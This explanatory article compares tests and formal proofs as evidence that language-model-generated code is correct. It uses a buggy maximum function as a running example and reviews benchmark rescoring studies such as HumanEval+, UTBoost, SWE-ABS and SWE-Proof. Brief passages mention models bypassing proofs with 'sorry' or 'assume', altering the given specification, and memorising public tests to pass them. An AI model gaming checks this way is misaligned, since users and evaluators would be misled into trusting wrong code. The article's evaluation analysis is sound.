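# Tests and formal proofs as evidence that generated code is correct, and how end-to-end scoring changes benchmark results

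## What does it mean to test, prove and score a generated program?

Large language models now write a great deal of software, and people need to check whether it is correct. They usually test a program by running it on some inputs and comparing its outputs with the right answers. Formal verification takes more work. It starts from a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do and ends with a computer-checked proof that the program does it on every allowed input. Because of the work involved, this method used to be mostly confined to safety-critical software. Language models can write proofs as well as programs, so researchers have begun to ask them for both at once, a task known as verified code generation or "vericoding". Researchers have also built benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) to measure how well the models do it. A model's score can depend heavily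 on whether the benchmark counts passed tests or accepted proofs.

### A function with a bug

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that returns the largest element of a non-empty list of integers, and the model writes this in Python:

```python
def largest(xs):
    m = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > m:
            m = x
    return m
```

The function goes through the list with a running maximum `m` and replaces `m` whenever it finds a larger element. The mistake is in the second line, which starts `m` at 0 instead of at the first element of the list. The function correctly returns 3 on [3, 1, 2] and 5 on [5]. On [-2, -7] it returns 0, which isn't in the list, because neither element is larger than 0. It fails on exactly the lists whose elements are all negative.

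A *test* is an input together with its expected output, such as [3, 1, 2] with 3. A *test suite* is a finite set of tests, and a program passes the suite if it passes every test in it. The buggy function passes a suite made of [3, 1, 2] and [5], but fails if we add [-2, -7] with the expected output -2. That one failure is enough to show that the function is wrong, provided the expected output is right.

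The bug is invented, but at least one well-known test suite would miss it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They scored programs by running them because the earlier practice of comparing the generated text with a reference solution doesn't account for the many ways to write a correct program. Problem 35 asks for the maximum of a list. In the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, a running maximum that starts at 0 passes both of that problem's tests: [1, 2, 3] and an eleven-element list whose largest element is 124.

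### The specification

A *specification* is a formal statement of what a program must do. It has two parts. The *precondition* $P$ fixes which inputs are allowed, and the *postcondition* $Q$ relates the inputs to the outputs. For the largest element, with $xs$ for the list and $m$ for the result:

$$P(xs):\; xs \neq [\,]$$

$$Q(xs, m):\; m \in xs \;\land\; \forall x \in xs,\; x \leq m$$

In words, the conditions are that the list is not empty, the result is in the list, and no element of the list exceeds the result. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same function and postcondition to explain its system, which plans a program and its proof together. The paper defines a program as correct if, on every input satisfying $P$, it terminates and returns an output satisfying $Q$.

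This specification contains no example inputs and no method for computing a maximum, so a loop, a recursive function and a sort that takes the last element could all satisfy it. The buggy function violates it on [-2, -7], where it returns 0. The second half of $Q$ holds because 0 is at least as large as both elements, but the first half fails because 0 is not in the list. The second half holds for the buggy function on every list, so a specification with only that half would be too weak to catch the bug.

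A *proof* that a program meets its specification is an argument that covers every allowed input. There are infinitely many non-empty lists of integers, so no test suite could cover them all. No such proof exists for the buggy function, because it does not meet its specification. A *verifier* is software that accepts or rejects such a proof. The verifiers commonly used with language models come in two kinds.

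### Solvers and invariants

Dafny is a programming language designed for verification, and Verus is a tool that verifies programs written in Rust. In both, the specification sits in the source code next to the program. In Dafny, preconditions follow the keyword `requires` and postconditions follow `ensures` (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026, *AxDafny*). The verifier turns the program and specification into a list of logical conditions and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically searches for proofs of formulas about numbers, arrays and the like. If the solver proves every condition, the program is verified.

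Loops are where the solver needs help, because a loop may run any number of times. The help is a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true before the loop starts and again after every pass. Here is the loop of the corrected function in Dafny:

```
m := xs[0];
var i := 1;
while i < |xs|
  invariant 1 <= i <= |xs|
  invariant m in xs
  invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> xs[k] <= m
{
  if xs[i] > m { m := xs[i]; }
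  i := i + 1;
}
```

The second invariant is that `m` is an element of the list. The third is that `m` is at least as large as everything the loop has looked at so far. The solver has to establish that the invariants hold on entry, which they do because `m` is the first element and the loop has looked only at that one. It has to establish that a single pass preserves them. And when the loop stops, `i` equals the length of the list, so "everything so far" has become "everything", and the postcondition follows. (Dafny also wants an argument that the loop ends. Here `i` rises by one each time until it reaches the length of the list.)

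The general rule comes from the logic of programs that Tony Hoare published in 1969, and Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, give it in this form:

$$\frac{\{I \land B\}\; C\; \{I\}}{\{I\}\; \text{while } B \text{ do } C\; \{I \land \neg B\}}$$

$I$ is the invariant, $B$ the loop condition and $C$ the body of the loop. The braces before and after a command contain the conditions that are true before and after it runs. So if each pass of the body preserves $I$, then $I$ still holds when the loop finishes, and $B$ is false.

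With the bug restored, `m` and `i` both start at 0, and the invariant `m in xs` fails on entry because 0 need not be in the list. The weaker invariant "`m` is 0 or `m` is in `xs`" holds on entry and after every pass, but it doesn't imply the postcondition when the loop ends. No other invariant can work either, because one that passed every check would prove that the buggy program meets its postcondition, which is false.

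### Proof assistants

Lean, which belongs to the other kind, is a programming language and a *proof assistant*. A user can write a program in it, state a theorem about that program, and write the proof, usually as a script of commands called tactics. A small core program, the *kernel*, then checks every step of the resulting proof, including any that Lean's automation helped to find.

Li and colleagues give two Lean versions of the largest-element function, which show that the way a program is written affects how hard it is to prove correct. In the recursive version, the maximum of a one-element list is that element, and the maximum of a longer list is the larger of its first element and the maximum of the rest. The proof is an induction with the same two cases. The other version uses a *fold*, roughly a functional programmer's loop, to carry a running maximum along the list, starting from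 the first element. It is shorter but harder to prove correct, because induction doesn't work directly on the specification. The proof first needs a more general lemma: for any starting value $s$ and any list $ys$, the result of the fold is in the list $s :: ys$ ($ys$ with $s$ added at the front), and no element of $s :: ys$ exceeds it.

This lemma plays the same role as the loop invariant in Dafny. It also explains the bug. When $s$ is 0, the lemma guarantees only that the result is in the list with 0 added at the front, so for [-2, -7] it allows a result of 0, which is not in the original list.

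An SMT solver saves a lot of writing, but it may run forever or return "unknown" (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *AlgoVeri*), and Gloeckle and colleagues write that its failures give little guidance on what to fix. Lean shows the open goals, but the model has to work out how to prove them. WybeCoder combines the two approaches by sending conditions to a solver first and proving the remaining ones interactively in Lean.

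A rejection from either kind of verifier is weaker evidence that a program is wrong than a failed test. Without the line `invariant m in xs` in the corrected loop, Dafny can no longer prove the postcondition, though the program that runs is the same and still correct. Zhao and colleagues score such a case as a failure. A low score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't distinguish wrong programs from correct ones that lack a proof.

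Verifiers also provide ways to skip a proof, here called *proof bypasses*. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and in Dafny, `assume` makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. Bypasses are useful while work is in progress. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gives the model a Lean file with `sorry` wherever code or a proof is missing, and its prompt allows the model to leave some in place during early turns. But bypasses disqualify a finished answer. Breen and colleagues reject any Dafny file that relies on `assume`, and any file in which the model has changed the specification it was supposed to meet.

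### What the benchmark supplies

A complete task in verified code generation has four parts: a description in ordinary language, a specification, the code, and a proof that the code meets the specification. The benchmark always provides the description, usually with a function signature (the function's name and the types of its inputs and output). The model has to write some or all of the other three parts, and the difficulty depends on which ones.

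DafnyBench gives the model existing verified programs with only the invariants and assertions removed, and the model has to restore enough of them for Dafny to accept the file. In the running example, the model would receive the corrected loop without its three invariant lines. AlgoVeri, which covers 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, supplies the specification, and the model has to write the code and the proof.

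*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 Lean tasks in which each stage can be evaluated alone or combined with others. A model may write a specification with or without seeing the code, or code with or without seeing the specification. In the hardest setting, it gets only the description and the signature and writes everything else. A model that writes its own specification could restate its code as the specification, bug included, which would make the proof trivial. *VERINA* therefore requires a proof that the code meets the *reference specification*, which is supplied with the benchmark and treated as correct. It scores the model's own specification separately by comparing it with the reference. It also checks generated code separately by running tests, whereas *CLEVER* (2025), another Lean benchmark that starts from a description, leaves tests out of its success criterion.

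### The scores

The *compilation rate* is the share of all tasks for which the generated text is well-formed and type-checks. It is the weakest of the usual measures, because the buggy function would compile in Lean or Dafny, and so would a Lean file whose proofs all consist of `sorry`, though with a warning. A high compilation rate is still not guaranteed in a language that models have seen little of. Gloeckle and colleagues cite a rate of only 12.5% for leading models on VeriBench, a 2025 benchmark for translating Python into verified Lean.

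The *proof acceptance rate* is the share of all tasks for which the verifier accepts the proof and the proof uses no forbidden shortcut. The *end-to-end rate* is the share of all tasks for which every required stage succeeds on the same task. The success rates of the separate stages don't determine this rate. If a model writes a correct specification on 60% of tasks and correct code on 60%, it may get both right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of tasks, depending on how much the successes overlap.

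Models also produce different answers to the same prompt, so a score depends on how many attempts they get. The standard way to handle this is *pass@k*, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ generated attempts succeeds. Simply generating $k$ attempts and checking whether any of them works gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number $n$ of samples for each problem (they used 200), count the number $c$ that are correct, and calculate

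$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which they average over all problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples, picked at random from the $n$, are all failures. With 10 samples of which 3 are correct, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is $1 - 21/252$, or about 0.92. The tempting shortcut $1 - (1 - 0.3)^5$ gives 0.83, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. The choice of $k$ can change the picture completely: their model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

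The formula works for any definition of "correct". On HumanEval, a correct sample is one that passes the tests, so every copy of the buggy function would add to $c$ on problem 35. On a verified benchmark, it is one whose proof the verifier accepts. The definition affects how useful a large $k$ is in practice. As Chen and colleagues observe, pass@k is equivalent to having an oracle with access to the tests pick the best of $k$ samples, and the user of a coding assistant often has no such oracle. Someone who already has a specification can run the verifier on all $k$ attempts and keep one that it accepts.

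Papers differ more in what they count as one attempt than in the formula they use for pass@k. In some of their experiments, Ye and colleagues use pass@k for the success rate after $k$ rounds in which the model revises its proof using Lean's error messages, so the attempts are not independent. Gloeckle and colleagues count a whole agent run as one attempt, and each run can include up to 32 turns of interaction with Lean. Their pass@16 uses 16 agents per task and so allows up to 512 turns, while pass@16 on HumanEval allows 16 single tries.

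## How much does a passing test suite establish?

HumanEval counts a program as correct if it passes about eight tests, and the buggy `largest` function passes. Dijkstra (1970) explained the same problem in *Notes on Structured Programming*, using the example of a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are $2^{54}$ possible pairs, or about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years.

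The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so it has to be right on all of them. A sample may miss entire classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that one can't convincingly demonstrate that the circuit is correct by looking only at its inputs and outputs. One has to reason about its structure, and he thought the same was true of programs. His corollary, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, became famous.

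(That particular multiplier would no longer be a problem. A thousand processors doing a billion multiplications a second each would get through all the pairs in about five hours. For 64-bit integers, the same machines would need about $10^{19}$ years.)

In CACM's *A Fundamental Duality of Software Engineering*, Bertrand Meyer asks what a function gives for 6 if it gives 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 for the inputs 0 to 5. The obvious answer is 36, but the function $-10 + 5x + |2x-3| + |2x-7|$ has the same six values and gives 34. A program that computes it would pass six tests of squaring but return 8,980 for the square of 1000 instead of 1,000,000.

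### When tests can prove a program correct

Dijkstra's "never" has exceptions. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, if a function has finitely many possible inputs, we can prove it correct by trying them all. Suppose `largest` had to work only on lists of one to three integers between -2 and 2. There are 155 such lists (5 + 25 + 125), and testing them all would find the bug, because the function fails on the 14 that contain only negative numbers.

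Even exhaustive tests cover only the compiled program that ran. *Exhaustive Testing is Not a Proof of Correctness* gives the example of a C function that should return its argument for any integer from -5 to 5, but whose body is empty. Compiled without optimisation, it happened to return the right answer for all eleven inputs. With optimisation, it returned 17 for the input 5 and 1,322,972,520 for -5.

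For infinite domains, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, states their conditions formally. Let $D$ be the set of allowed inputs, and let $OK(d)$ mean that the program behaves correctly on input $d$. A *criterion* $C$ is a rule that says which test sets $T \subseteq D$ are good enough. The program passes $T$ if $OK(t)$ holds for every $t$ in $T$. The criterion is *reliable* if all the test sets it accepts give the same verdict:

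$$\forall T_1, T_2 \subseteq D:\; C(T_1) \land C(T_2) \Rightarrow \big(\text{pass}(T_1) \Leftrightarrow \text{pass}(T_2)\big)$$

It is *valid* if, for every input on which the program is wrong, it accepts some test set that the program fails:

$$\forall d \in D:\; \neg OK(d) \Rightarrow \exists T \subseteq D:\; C(T) \land \neg\text{pass}(T)$$

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, passing one test set that it accepts proves the program correct. Suppose the program passes an accepted set but is wrong somewhere. Validity implies that it fails some other accepted set. Reliability then implies that it fails every accepted set, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

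For the buggy `largest`, the criterion "every list in the set contains a positive number" is reliable, because the function passes every such set, but it isn't valid, because none of them exposes the bug. The criterion "any non-empty set of lists" is valid but not reliable, since [5] passes and [-5] fails. "At least one list is all negative" is both valid and reliable, but choosing it depends on knowing the bug. It would not be reliable for a slightly different bug, such as starting `m` at -1000, because the function would then be right on [-5] and wrong on [-2000].

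Bougé therefore describes testing as a special case of proving. Someone has to prove that the criterion is reliable and valid, and the rest is running tests. No general method can supply that proof. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, showed that no effective procedure can produce, for every program, a test set that reveals an error whenever the program has one, even though such a set always exists. For an incorrect program, one input on which it fails is enough.

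Extra knowledge about the program can make up for this. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that finitely many tests can establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set of programs. If we knew that a function was either the buggy `largest` or the corrected one, running it on the single input [-2] would show which it was. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* derives a testing method by considering only control structures that a finite-state machine can model. A program generated by a language model is not guaranteed to meet either condition.

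### Why running every line is not enough

In practice, testers use criteria they can measure. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, surveys many of them. *Statement coverage*, often called line coverage, requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. *Branch coverage* requires them to exercise every transfer of control, so each `if` condition has to be true at least once and false at least once. *Path coverage* requires them to follow every route through the program from start to finish.

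Testing the buggy `largest` on the single list [3, 1, 2] achieves full statement and branch coverage. The condition `x > m` is true for 3, so `m = x` runs, and it is false for 1 and 2. The function correctly returns 3. The faulty line `m = 0` also runs, but coverage records only that it ran, not whether 0 was the right value.

Path coverage requires far more. Each element of a list either replaces `m` or doesn't, so there are $2^n$ paths for lists of length $n$, and no limit on $n$. Even tests that covered all these paths might miss the bug. A list without negative numbers can produce any pattern of replacements, with a number larger than `m` wherever `m` should change and 0 wherever it shouldn't. The buggy function returns the right answer for every such list. In Goodenough and Gerhart's terms, path coverage is valid for this function but not reliable. *Program Testing Complexity and Test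 Criteria* (1980) found that statement, branch and path coverage are all far from sufficient even for very restricted classes of programs.

*Mutation testing* does better here. The tester makes small faulty changes to the program and checks whether they change the output of any test. One possible change to `largest` is to start `m` at `xs[0]` instead of 0, which in this case corrects the program. The tests [3, 1, 2] and [5] give the same outputs for both versions, so the tester learns that the suite doesn't distinguish between the two starting values. Finding this gap depends on someone trying that particular change.

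### What random tests show

Instead of trying to prove that a program never fails, we can estimate how often it does. Suppose a tester draws $N$ inputs independently from the distribution of use, meaning that each input comes up as often in the tests as it will in real life. If the program fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs in use, it passes all $N$ tests with probability $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

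$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. With 8 tests and no failures, the exact bound is 31%, so the program could plausibly fail on almost a third of its inputs. (The approximation gives 37.5% because it is poor for so few tests.) With 246 tests, the bound falls to 1.2%. Showing with the same confidence that a program fails at most once in $10^9$ runs takes about 3 billion tests with no failures.

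The bound doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below it. For a statement of that kind one needs a prior, a probability distribution over failure rates that expresses what one believed before testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work this out for a program that runs continuously. With a gamma distribution as the prior, with parameters $a$ and $b$, a program that has run for time $t_0$ without failing will survive a further time $t$ with probability

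$$\left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^{a}$$

Setting $a = 1$ and $b$ close to 0 represents having almost no prior opinion. The probability for $t = t_0$ is then one half. So a year without failures gives only an even chance of another such year, unless there is some other reason to trust the program.

### Very high reliability

Some software has to meet much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail with probability at most $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take about 114 years on average. An estimate based on one failure has a large statistical error, so a proper test would take longer.

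Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from how fast the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, using data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing.

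Running several separately written versions of a program and taking a vote on their outputs doesn't solve the problem either, because the versions may fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if they failed independently.

Littlewood and Strigini agree that the obstacle is a shortage of evidence, which better statistics can't fix. Even if engineers achieved such reliability, they wouldn't know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. One response is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

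These results don't rule out statistical testing in general. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could meet the same target after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Their objection applies to flight control, which needs ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Many programs that language models write are small functions, and 3 billion tests of a function that runs in a microsecond take 50 minutes.

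The harder part is knowing whether 3 billion outputs are right. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), writing that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The bigger doubts are then whether the software that runs the tests works and whether the method of judging the outputs can be trusted. They also complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Butler and Finelli also caution that, at these levels of reliability, no experiment can show whether formal verification works better than competing methods.

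### Why benchmark suites fall short of the bound

The 31% bound on the failure rate after eight passing tests assumes that the tests are random draws from the distribution of use. HumanEval has about eight tests per problem, but they are hand-written, so the bound doesn't apply. Hand-written tests may find more bugs than random ones, if whoever wrote them thought of negative numbers, or they may find fewer. The distribution of use is also unclear, and the failure rate depends on it. The buggy `largest` never fails on exam marks but nearly always fails on January temperatures in Siberia.

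The expected outputs may also be wrong. Suppose a benchmark's author gets them by running a reference solution that has the same bug as `largest`. The expected output for [-2, -7] is then 0, so the buggy function passes and a correct one fails. The *oracle problem* is testing theorists' name for the general difficulty of deciding whether an output is right.

Public tests can also end up in a model's training data. A model that has seen them could write a program that handles those inputs and not much else, and its score would be no evidence of how it handles other inputs. People can write such programs too. In the CACM post, Meyer recalls evaluating a system that a contractor had built for his employer. The contract specified 15 test cases. The system handled all of them perfectly but did little else, and the company had to pay.

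A common way to use a language model is to generate many programs and keep one that passes the tests. If each program fails on 31% of inputs, it has a 5% chance of passing eight random tests. Among a hundred such programs with independent failures, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. The 95% bound therefore doesn't apply to a program chosen this way.

Wrong programs that pass the tests cause more trouble when few of the candidates are correct. Suppose that on a hard task 3% of a model's programs are correct, another 2% are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail. A hundred independent attempts almost always include one that passes, but a user who picks a passing program at random gets a wrong one about 40% of the time. If 90% were correct and the same 2% were wrong but passed, that figure would be only about 2%. Selection by tests is therefore least reliable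 on hard tasks, where people have the most reason to make many attempts. A similar problem arises when a model keeps revising one program until it passes.

If random tests are available, the tester can correct for this in two simple ways. One is to run the chosen program on tests that weren't used to choose it, so that the ordinary bound applies. The other is to use more tests from the start. With a hundred candidates, keeping the chance of accepting any program with a 31% failure rate below 5% takes 21 tests instead of 8. How often programs that pass benchmark suites are wrong in practice has to be measured.

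### What tests do well

A test runs the actual program on a real machine, with the user's compiler and libraries. Running the optimised version was enough to expose the empty C function. Meyer thinks it foolish to use tests in place of specifications, but he still considers them useful after a successful proof. They can reveal faults in the compiler, the platform or the proof tools, and they cover matters that specifications usually leave out, such as speed and ease of use. Tests also require less expertise, since someone who couldn't write a postcondition can still see that the largest element of [-2, -7] is -2.

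Random testing can be much stronger than a few fixed examples, and Chen, Kuo and colleagues, in *Code Coverage of Adaptive Random Testing*, note that it can assess reliability as well as find failures. It needs a way to judge outputs that nobody has worked out in advance. *Property-based testing* does this by checking a condition that every correct output must satisfy. For `largest`, the condition can be the postcondition from the specification:

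```python
import random

for _ in range(1000):
    n = random.randint(1, 10)
    xs = [random.randint(-100, 100) for _ in range(n)]
    m = largest(xs)
    assert m in xs and all(x <= m for x in xs)
```

Each round makes a list of one to ten random integers, runs the function and stops with an error if the result violates the postcondition. About one list in ten, usually a short one, contains only negative numbers, so 29 rounds have a 95% chance of finding the bug and a thousand rounds are practically certain to find it.

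The choice of inputs still matters. If every list had 20 elements, fewer than one in a million would be all negative, and the same thousand rounds would almost certainly miss the bug. The condition matters too, because if the test checked only the second half, `all(x <= m for x in xs)`, the buggy function would pass every round.

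## How often are programs that pass their tests wrong?

Researchers usually measure how often programs that pass their tests are wrong by taking programs that passed a benchmark's tests, searching more thoroughly for inputs that make them fail, and counting the programs that fail. The result depends on how thorough the search is and on who decides what counts as a failure.

### HumanEval with eighty times as many tests

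Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) added tests to HumanEval in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* For each problem, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests, and asked for about 30 new inputs that might make a program fail. A program then made small random changes to those inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an element of a list, to produce up to a thousand more. The expected output was whatever the reference solution returned. The new version, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, up from 9.6.

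With one program per problem, the new tests lowered GPT-4's score from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Of the 145 GPT-4 programs that passed the original tests, 20 failed the new ones, or about one in seven. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, were no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the new ones.

One of ChatGPT's wrong programs was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them correctly, but then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. The original tests missed the mistake because their inputs were too small.

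Liu and colleagues also checked which of the new tests mattered most by adding only a few of them to the original suite. With tests chosen to exercise the same branches as the full suite, the reduced suite had about 11 tests per problem and caught only 4 of GPT-4's 20 wrong programs. With tests chosen to detect the same artificial bugs, as in mutation testing, it caught 9. With tests that had caught other models' wrong programs, it had about 14 tests per problem and caught 16. So a few tests aimed at mistakes that models actually make caught nearly as many wrong programs as hundreds of others.

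The new tests depend on the reference solutions, and 18 of those were faulty. One checks whether a date is valid using a condition of the form "the month has 30 days and the day is less than 1 or greater than 30". Python evaluates this as "(the month has 30 days and the day is less than 1) or the day is greater than 30", so the function rejects 31 December. No original test exposed the error. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions before using them.

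### Patches for real software

HumanEval problems are small and self-contained. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is an *issue*, usually a bug report, and the model has to write a *patch*, a set of edits to the project's code. The model doesn't see the tests, which the project's developers wrote alongside their own fix, here called the *reference patch*. Some of the tests fail before the fix and should pass after it, and the rest check that nothing else has broken. Two commonly used subsets are SWE-bench Lite, with 300 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks that software engineers checked.

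The developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, so they had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix that someone else might write. For example, one task in the plotting library seaborn concerns a function that fits a curve to points $(x, y)$ and should handle missing values. The original test has missing values in both $x$ and $y$. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the test but fails when only $x$ has missing values.

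In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests to find wrong patches that had passed the original tests. They ran the new tests on the reference patch and on patches that had passed the original tests, and two of the researchers inspected by hand the cases where the results differed. They found 176 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Lite and 169 in SWE-bench Verified. Correcting the scores changed the ranks of 40.9% of entries on the Lite leaderboard and 24.4% on the Verified leaderboard.

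SWE-bench also accepted some wrong patches because it misread test logs. It parses a log to work out which tests passed, and the parser made mistakes, such as treating the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. In SWE-bench Verified, the new tests exposed 92 wrong patches and a repaired parser exposed 79, with a small overlap. Parsing errors accounted for nearly half of the wrongly accepted patches there, and more tests would not have fixed those errors.

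In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched the same 500 Verified tasks much harder, in two stages. In the first, GPT-5 writes tests after seeing the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests. A program then finds the lines of code that affect the patched lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 writes more tests for any of those lines that the tests don't yet run.

In the second stage, a model writes patches that look plausible and pass the existing tests but contain a subtle mistake. A majority vote of three model judgements determines whether each patch behaves differently from the reference patch. GPT-5 then writes tests to reject those that behave differently. If a test also rejects a patch that behaves the same as the reference, GPT-5 loosens the test.

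The top 30 agents on the leaderboard had produced 11,041 passing patches, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Scores fell by 14.56 points on average. The first-stage tests alone lowered them by 11.30 points, about one of which came from the search for unexecuted lines. The tests built from wrong patches lowered them by over three more points, which fits what Liu and colleagues found about coverage.

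UTBoost's tests reject only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, so using them alone would suggest that fewer than 1% of the passing patches were wrong. The SWE-ABS tests are also finite, so they may have missed wrong patches too.

Their figure could also be too high. Yu, Cao and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found that in 53 of them the new tests required something specific to the reference patch. They corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks entirely lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or about 15%.

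The paper's main example is debatable. The task was to change the web framework Django so that it passes the database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The reference patch converts the password to a string first, but 25 agents' patches don't, so they fail if the password is stored as a number. The issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. Developers might disagree about whether this is a bug, since one could argue that passwords are strings.

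Most of the rejected patches don't seem to be like this, though. Two of the researchers classified a sample of 100 and found 47 with faulty logic and 35 that handled the main case but missed others. Only 7 had a type mismatch.

The researchers also tried 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger code changes and several programming languages. Pro's tasks were harder, and the best agent solved 45.89% of them at the time, but its tests were no better. The new tests lowered scores on the 150 tasks by an average of 16.46 points.

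### Reading the code instead

Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, judged patches by reading them. They took 212 small changes from the history of eight C projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Three models were given the file, a description of the change, and one attempt each. Two PhD students independently compared every result with the human version and traced what it would do on inputs that trigger the bug, and they reached the same verdict on every patch.

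GPT-4o's patches passed the project's own tests in 124 of the 143 cases where the tests could run (86.7%), but the students judged only 69 of its 212 patches correct. On FFmpeg, all 56 patches whose tests ran passed, but only 10 of the 75 patches were correct, so at least 46 of the passing patches were wrong. The same subtraction for each project shows that at least 69 of the 124 passing patches (56%) were wrong.

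This is far more than on SWE-bench, probably because many of these changes came without a new test. For those changes, the existing tests check only that old features still work, so a patch that changes nothing will pass. On FFmpeg, GPT-4o returned the code unchanged eight times. Every SWE-bench task has at least one test that the unfixed code fails, so an empty patch can't succeed there.

The models were also weak by current standards. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other two were small enough to run on a laptop, so the 56% is weak evidence about current agents on SWE-bench. It is more useful as a warning to a developer who asks for a bug fix in a project that has no test for that bug.

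### SWE-Proof: specifications for 500 real issues

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) adds formal specifications and proofs to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the median task, a single test checks the fix, and about 50 others check that nothing else broke. A specification can cover inputs that the single test leaves out.

One task comes from the plotting library Matplotlib, which cut off parts of some histograms because it computed the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The specification requires the smallest box that contains all the points, so every point must lie inside the box and each side must touch a point. This is essentially the specification of `largest`, applied to four sides.

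Language-model agents wrote the specifications with access to the issue, the reference patch and the hidden tests. They also wrote a version of the fix in a language that a verifier can handle. Ma and colleagues used three verifiers: Nagini, which checks annotated Python; Velvet, which checks loop-based programs inside Lean with the help of a solver; and plain Lean. The fixed version has to pass verification, while the original buggy version and most versions with a small artificial bug have to fail.

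Proving everything a fix relies on would mean verifying much of Django or Matplotlib. So if the new code calls a function that the fix doesn't change, the specification may include an *axiom*, a statement about that function that the proof assumes. In the Matplotlib task, the axiom is that a sampling function, in its "keep all" mode, returns every point in the original order.

Axioms are risky because a false one can make a wrong program provable. Ma and colleagues ran the real functions on many inputs and rejected an axiom after a single violation. They also banned axioms about any function that the fix changes, since such an axiom could assume that the bug was gone. They kept the remaining axioms weak. In a Django task about deleting records, for example, the axiom for the database call guarantees a non-negative count of deleted rows but doesn't specify when the database may reject the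 deletion, so no proof can rely on that. Of the 500 tasks, 350 need no axiom under any of the verifiers. The Lean versions use 3 axioms in total and the Nagini versions use 264, because Lean can usually define a function outright instead of describing it with an axiom.

The proof applies to the version written for the verifier, while the tests run on a separate Python patch. To check that the two match, Ma and colleagues compared the verified version with the real patched function on at least 100,000 inputs per task, and had language models look for differences. Velvet and Lean code first had to be translated into Python, a step Ma and colleagues call the weakest link.

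Ma and colleagues then gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 85.0% of them according to the hidden tests. For each passing patch, another agent received the formal specification and searched for an input on which the patch was wrong. A counterexample counted only if the patch failed on it and the reference patch passed. If the search was inconclusive, the patch still counted as passing. Rejecting the patches with valid counterexamples lowered the score to 58.2%.

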